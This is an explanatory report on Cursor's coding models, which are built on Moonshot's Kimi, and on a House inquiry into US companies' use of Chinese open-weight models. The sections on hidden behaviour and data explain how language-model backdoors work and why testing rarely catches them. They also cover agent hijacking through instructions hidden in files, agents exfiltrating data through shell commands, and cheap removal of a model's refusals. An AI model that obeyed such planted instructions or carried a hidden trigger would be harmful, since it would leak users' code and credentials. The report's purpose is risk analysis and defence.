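| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7 | 37.3 | 72.7 | $4 / $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.8 | 57.9 | 70.0 | $10 / $50 |

Grok 4.7 was about level with OpenAI's model and behind Anthropic's on two of the three tests. It cost much less than either. By mid-November, the best score on CursorBench 4.0 was 14 points above Grok 4.7's.

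### The models on sale in December 2026

In late November, Cursor's *Models & Pricing* listed four models of its own. Prices are per million input and output tokens.

| Model | Base | Standard price | Fast price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | A new base, larger than Grok 4.6's | $2 / $6 | $4 / $12 |
| Grok 4.6 | A base smaller than Grok 4.7's, not further described | $2 / $6 | $4 / $12 |
| Grok 4.5 | A new mixture-of-experts base | $2 / $6 | $4 / $18 |
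| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | $0.50 / $2.50 | $3 / $15 |

Cursor calls the three Grok models "jointly trained by Cursor and SpaceXAI". Tech Dev Notes (2026), which tracks changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded the removal of Composer 2's page on 8 July, the day Grok 4.5 came out and less than four months after Composer 2 did.

Composer 2.5 is the cheapest of the four only in its standard version. If all of them used the same number of tokens, the 20-turn job would cost $0.35 with standard Composer 2.5, $0.93 with standard Grok 4.7 and $1.47 with Composer 2.5 Fast. Customers who choose the fast version therefore pay more per token than they would for Cursor's flagship, in return for speed.

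Cursor now also resells Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.7 Code under their own names as third-party models, although it hides both by default.

The company's new subscriptions favor its own models. The weekly allowance covers only Grok and Composer, and customers on the $30 plan and above pay list price for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Access to those models may have become less secure. Ehsan wrote that OpenAI had reportedly planned to cut Cursor off on 12 November, then granted an extension with no end date. SpaceX has not confirmed this. When SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, it said third-party models would stay, and Truell promised to keep "doubling down" on choice.

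### A lasting method or a temporary step?

Cursor's recent history mostly supports the view that its open-weight base was temporary. Cassano had hoped to use a base of Cursor's own, and the company announced one in the same post as its second Kimi model. Less than two months later, it had a stronger model that did not depend on Moonshot. In July, Cursor said it would keep Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size, so the commentator handyai was premature in concluding in *Model Drop* the same day that the Composer line "appears to be dead". But the new version that Cursor said in July was "coming soon" had not appeared by early December, and in November the menu on Cursor's home page listed Grok instead of Composer. There is also a plan to explore phasing out Chinese models, which could end the Kimi-based line even if it still sells well.

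Cursor built two successful models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, from one free base. Composer 2.5 nearly matched Opus 4.7, which suggests that Kimi K2.5 still had room to improve with further training. It was still in the catalog almost seven months after its release because none of the Grok models could match its standard price. Cursor's *Available models* recommends it for interactive coding and describes it as capable enough for most tasks. Cursor has not said whether the next model of this size will start from Kimi, another open-weight model or a smaller Grok.

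Cursor could probably have afforded pretraining. By the estimate above, repeating Moonshot's two runs would have cost about $8 million in GPU time, less than Cursor spent on training Composer 2.5. Cassano explained that Cursor lacked experience and time in early 2026. Going well beyond Kimi was the expensive part, and Cursor did that only with computing power from a company that then bought it.

Most other startups won't find a partner with a million GPUs. They are more likely to choose between building on an open-weight model, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5, and pretraining their own for a few tens of millions of dollars. The open-weight base is likely to remain the better choice as long as developers like Moonshot keep releasing strong models on usable terms. Although Cursor meant to replace its two Kimi-based models, building them was useful preparation because it could use the same harness,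 RL environments and records of developers at work to train Grok.

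## Is it risky for American companies to build on Chinese open-weight models?

Building on a Chinese open-weight model carries risks, but for Composer 2 the clearest were political and commercial. Cursor ran the model through Fireworks, an American company, so using Kimi K2.5 did not in itself send customers' code to China. Researchers have found insecure code, censorship and weak resistance to attack in other Chinese models, mostly DeepSeek's. Those results are good reasons to test a product built on Kimi, but they don't show that Composer 2 had the same faults.

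### The letter to Anysphere

On 29 April 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to Michael Truell, Anysphere's chief executive, to open a joint investigation. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, also wrote to Airbnb, which used Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service.

The chairmen were concerned about Cursor because a coding tool may process a company's encryption, its login system and fixes for security holes that attackers don't yet know about. They wrote that Cursor had more than 50,000 business customers and that more than half of the Fortune 500 had adopted it. They also noted that Anysphere mentioned a common commercial security certification in its public materials but not FedRAMP, the US government's security authorization for cloud services.

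They asked Anysphere for:

1. documents on any relationship with Chinese companies, or with companies that Chinese entities own, control or fund;
2. documents on the choice of Kimi K2.5, including the alternatives, any risk assessments, and discussions of whether and when to disclose the base;
3. a full description of where customers' code and prompts go, who handles them and in which country;
4. every security test of a Chinese model in Cursor's products, or the reasons for not testing;
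5. its contracts with the companies that handle customers' code;
6. the steps it had taken, or planned, to keep data out of China, check base models for hidden vulnerabilities, and tell customers in real time which model was processing their data and where it came from.

The documents were due by 13 May and an in-person briefing by 20 May. The second request also covered Anysphere's communications with Moonshot and Fireworks about commercial terms, which could show whether Cursor had permission to leave out the Kimi name.

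The chairmen overstated Composer 2's performance in their letter. They wrote that its benchmark results "reportedly exceeded those of leading American models", although GPT-5.4 had scored higher on all three of Cursor's published tests.

By the end of July, the committees considered their discussions with both companies productive, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). They had also sent a letter to the food delivery company DoorDash.

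### The report of 20 November

The committees' public report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, is about 50 pages long and has a separate classified annex. In the foreword, the chairmen compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen argued that models could be even harder to remove, because a company can download one, modify it, rename it and build it into other products.

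Composer 2 fits that description well. The committees wrote that Anysphere had built it on a Moonshot model, "a fact that became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). But they also called Composer 2 Cursor's flagship model, although Composer 2.5 had already replaced it.

The committees wrote that Anysphere had told them it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". CNBC first reported this from an advance copy of the House report. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, points out that the plan is exploratory, with no decision or timetable. Cursor and its owner, SpaceX, did not respond to CNBC's request for comment.

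Anysphere cited geopolitical risk, not a security flaw in Kimi. The plan could affect Composer 2.5 and the Kimi models that Cursor resells. SpaceX has a further reason for caution because it depends heavily on US government contracts.

Airbnb ran customized versions of Qwen, a Chinese model family, on American servers. One handled about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarized about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash reported using 25 Chinese model families that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to a different model almost at once.

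Bot Mutiny, a small news site, read roughly the first 20 pages and found no accusation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law.

### Could customers' data reach China?

Moolenaar said in April that Chinese AI companies could give Beijing "data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). His claim assumes that the Chinese developer receives the data, which depends on who runs the model.

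If a customer uses a Chinese company's own app or API, the prompts go to that company. The House Select Committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek sends American users' data to China, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. Downloaded weights are a file of numbers, and the company that loads them onto its own hardware receives the prompts instead. Moonshot does not get a copy just because it trained the model.

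For Composer 2, the companies handling the code were therefore Cursor, Fireworks and their suppliers. The committees were right to ask for a complete list of them, because even one logging service in the wrong place could leak code, and that could matter more than where the weights came from. The use of Kimi K2.5 is not evidence that such a leak occurred.

Model weights cannot open an internet connection on their own, but in a coding agent the model can write a shell command that does, and the harness may run it. A model with hidden harmful behavior could send files to an outside server this way. Cursor can reduce the risk by restricting network access and asking the user to approve commands. The same precautions make sense with an American model, which can also make mistakes or follow an attacker's instructions.

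### Hidden behavior and hijacked agents

A backdoor is behavior that a model shows only after a particular trigger, because its developer or someone who tampered with its training data taught it to. For example, a model might write insecure login code only for a certain defense contractor. Moolenaar claimed that the models Airbnb and Anysphere used "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", but he gave no example from Kimi K2.5 or Composer 2 in the announcement.

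It is hard to rule out a backdoor by testing. Suppose the trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary requests. The chance that a tester sees it at least once in 10,000 requests is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 1 percent.

More than a million people use Cursor every day, so the trigger could still come up regularly. Downloadable weights help because researchers can run as many tests as they like and examine the model's internal calculations, but nobody can work out everything the model might do by reading its trillion parameters.

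Cursor's further training would not reliably remove a backdoor. RL discourages bad behavior that appears in rollouts. If the trigger never came up in Cursor's training tasks, the backdoor would never have lowered a reward. Training might still weaken the backdoor by accident, because it changes parameters that the backdoor shares with other behavior.

Agent hijacking is a better documented problem. An attacker hides instructions in material an agent is likely to read, such as a web page or a file in a code repository. The agent might open the file to learn how a project works, find a line telling it to upload the user's passwords, and obey. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American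 models.

That result does not apply to every Chinese model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI), NIST reported that it was potentially more resistant to hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. Resistance seems to depend on how a developer trains a model, so Composer 2 could be more or less resistant than Kimi K2.5. Customers would need a test of Composer 2 in Cursor's own harness to find out.

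### Does political censorship make code less secure?

The strongest evidence that a Chinese model can write worse code for political reasons comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which tested DeepSeek-R1. It first measured how often several models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained nothing political. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* gives these results:

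| Model | Answers with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| Western reasoning model, 120 billion parameters | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 19% |
| Smaller DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 43% |
| Western model, 70 billion parameters | 51% |

On ordinary prompts, the choice of model mattered much more than the country of origin. The full DeepSeek-R1 was slightly worse than the better of the two Western models in the table and much better than the other.

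CrowdStrike then added politically sensitive details that should not have affected the code. When it told DeepSeek-R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of answers with severe vulnerabilities rose by about eight percentage points to 27.2 percent, a relative increase of 43 percent (The Hacker News, 2025).

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the insecure code was an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's values, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. The model may have learned to associate terms such as "Uyghur" with something negative, and this may have affected its work on unrelated tasks.

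Kimi could have a similar problem, because Moonshot works under the same Chinese rules. But CrowdStrike's result concerns one DeepSeek model, and Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 extensively on code after Moonshot released it. That further training may have reduced any such problem, if the rewards penalized security flaws as well as failed tests. An easy way to check would be to give Composer 2.5 the same coding tasks with and without the political details.

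Censorship is better documented for the Kimi family. In results published by NIST, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a relative of K2.5, was about as heavily censored in Chinese as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that models from ten China-linked companies also steered users in subtler ways on subjects such as religion, culture and China's reputation.

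This matters a lot for a chatbot that answers history questions and much less for a tool that fixes a settings page. A developer could still run into it when using Composer to write text for a news website or build a filter for political posts.

### Dependence on later terms

Moonshot sets the license terms for every later model, and Kimi K3's license is already stricter than K2.5's. The House committees regard such licenses as the start of a "monetization phase", after a period of attracting users with low prices and free weights.

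Beijing could also restrict what Chinese companies release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy that would allow free release of basic capabilities, require a security review for the most advanced ones, and limit the most sensitive models to domestic use. A company that planned to move from one Kimi model to the next might find the new one unavailable outside China.

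The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Replacing a radio means sending someone up a tower, while DoorDash could switch most of its uses to another model almost immediately. Cursor would lose more than DoorDash because it would have to repeat its expensive RL on another base. But it could keep selling Composer 2.5 in the meantime, and its environments, reward system and harness would still work, as they did for the Grok models.

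### Did Moonshot copy American models?

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is a normal technique when the other model's owner allows it. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of doing it through fraudulent accounts. The letter to Anysphere gives a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Those figures cover all three companies, so they don't show Moonshot's share.

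Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a more specific accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They said six Chinese companies had broken American developers' terms of use, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the advisory, Moonshot had run a widespread campaign since at least mid-2025, using GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. The agencies said Moonshot wanted its models to gain skills in software engineering and mathematics, among other things.

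The agencies did not name Kimi K2.5 in their account of Moonshot, but Moonshot built K2.5 from K2. If the accusation is correct, K2.5 inherited whatever K2 had learned from GPT-4o, and so did Composer 2, which is built on K2.5.

It is hard to tell how much this contributed. The agencies estimated that the six companies together had extracted "billions of tokens". Even if Moonshot had used 10 billion of them for K2, that would be less than 0.1 percent of K2's 15 trillion pretraining tokens. But developers often use distilled answers in fine-tuning and RL, where a small amount of good data can have a large effect.

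Some details of the advisory are also doubtful. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled several models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose license doesn't forbid distillation. These problems are a reason not to rely on every item, but they don't refute the main accusation, which matches what Anthropic had already reported.

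Moonshot did not immediately respond to Semafor's request for comment for *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. After Moonshot released a model said to rival those of the best American labs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning developers found to have stolen intellectual property. The Next Web reported that China's Commerce Ministry responded by threatening "all necessary measures."

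Sanctions are probably the main way distillation could hurt a company like Cursor. Cursor did not distill the American models itself, and it never agreed to their terms on Moonshot's behalf. But if the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, an American company might not be able to sign or renew an agreement with it. The effect on weights the company had already downloaded under a public license would be less certain.

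The House committees also cited a Forbes report that American data-labeling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

### Reasons to use Chinese models anyway

The obvious reason to build on Chinese models is their low price. Technology executives including Coinbase's Brian Armstrong have publicly praised the savings, according to a July news report that Slashdot reposted. Airbnb said it prefers Qwen because it is "fast and cheap".

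Open weights also give a company more control than it has over a closed American model. The company can run its own copy, which nobody else can withdraw or change. It can keep its data on its own servers, repeat a test on the same version, and train the model to behave differently.

The committees' most alarming security evidence concerns attackers who download a Chinese model, so it doesn't really count against American companies that build on one. The committees reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that $4,400 of work had cut its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. This is a serious danger, but criminals would still have the weights if Airbnb and Cursor stopped using Chinese models.

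A complete ban would also be legally difficult. The law that presidents normally use to block foreign transactions exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. No court has decided whether model weights qualify. Congress could pass a specific law, as it did for TikTok in 2024, but a ban on publishing or sharing weights would probably face a free speech challenge. Enforcement would be hard too, because the files are already on many American computers and a renamed derivative may not be recognizable as Chinese.

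### How far behind are American open-weight models?

American open-weight models have improved since Cursor chose Kimi, but the best Chinese ones are still ahead. The House committees reported that the highest-ranked American model came tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models. They also wrote that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year.

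The gap is smaller when measured in time. Raschka calculated on 3 December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. An American company that limits itself to American open-weight models therefore gives up about three months of progress.

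A weaker model may be acceptable to a company that summarizes support calls, but it is harder for a coding company to accept because its customers quickly notice the difference. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (August 2026) lists coding and agent work among the areas where American open-weight models lag. Still, companies now have a realistic American option, which Cursor did not have in March.

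Both committees treated the lack of a competitive American model as part of the problem. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes the concern that American companies must choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, expected companies to ignore security "as always" when they could lower their initial costs (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). If he is right, a cheaper American model would do more than another warning to steer companies away from Chinese models.

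### What Congress might require

The committees made 12 recommendations, and an American open-weight AI initiative was one of them. Several others would affect a product like Composer directly:

- **A provenance standard** would set out how companies document where a model came from.
- **An AI bill of materials** would list the models inside a product, much as a label lists the ingredients in food.
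- **Limits on federal use** would bar Chinese-developed models from government systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions.
- **Limits on critical infrastructure** would bar them from high-risk functions in systems such as power grids.
- **Systematic testing** would give companies better evidence about particular Chinese models.

The first two measures would have dealt with the original complaint about Composer 2, because customers could have learned about Kimi K2.5 without intercepting Cursor's traffic. They would also cost little compared with retraining a model. A federal ban would be much more disruptive. Even a private company might have to stop using Composer 2.5 on government contracts, and might find it simpler to switch the model off everywhere.

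Such a rule would need a clear definition of a "Chinese-developed" model. Moonshot pretrained the base of Composer 2.5, but Cursor says it provided 85 percent of the computation itself. If the definition covered only models that Chinese companies release themselves, a company could avoid the rule by fine-tuning and renaming one. If it covered every derivative, a lightly modified copy of Kimi would be treated the same as a model with months of American training. The chairmen's warning about renamed models suggests they would prefer the broader definition.

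Another approach is to apply the same tests to every model, whatever its origin. An article on the legal site Just Security proposes standards for resistance to hijacking, backdoors and political alignment with a foreign adversary, and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That prediction seems too confident given CAISI's mixed results for GLM-5.2. Tests also cannot reliably rule out a rare backdoor, but they would measure the product customers use, including any improvements from further training. NIST can already issue such guidelines, though it cannot make them binding.

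Congress had apparently not enacted any of the 12 recommendations by early December. The Select Committee had already suggested federal procurement limits in its 2025 report on DeepSeek. In September, Congress was advancing a separate bill to promote American open-weight models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American companies are still free to build on Kimi, but those that sell to the government have reason to prepare a replacement.
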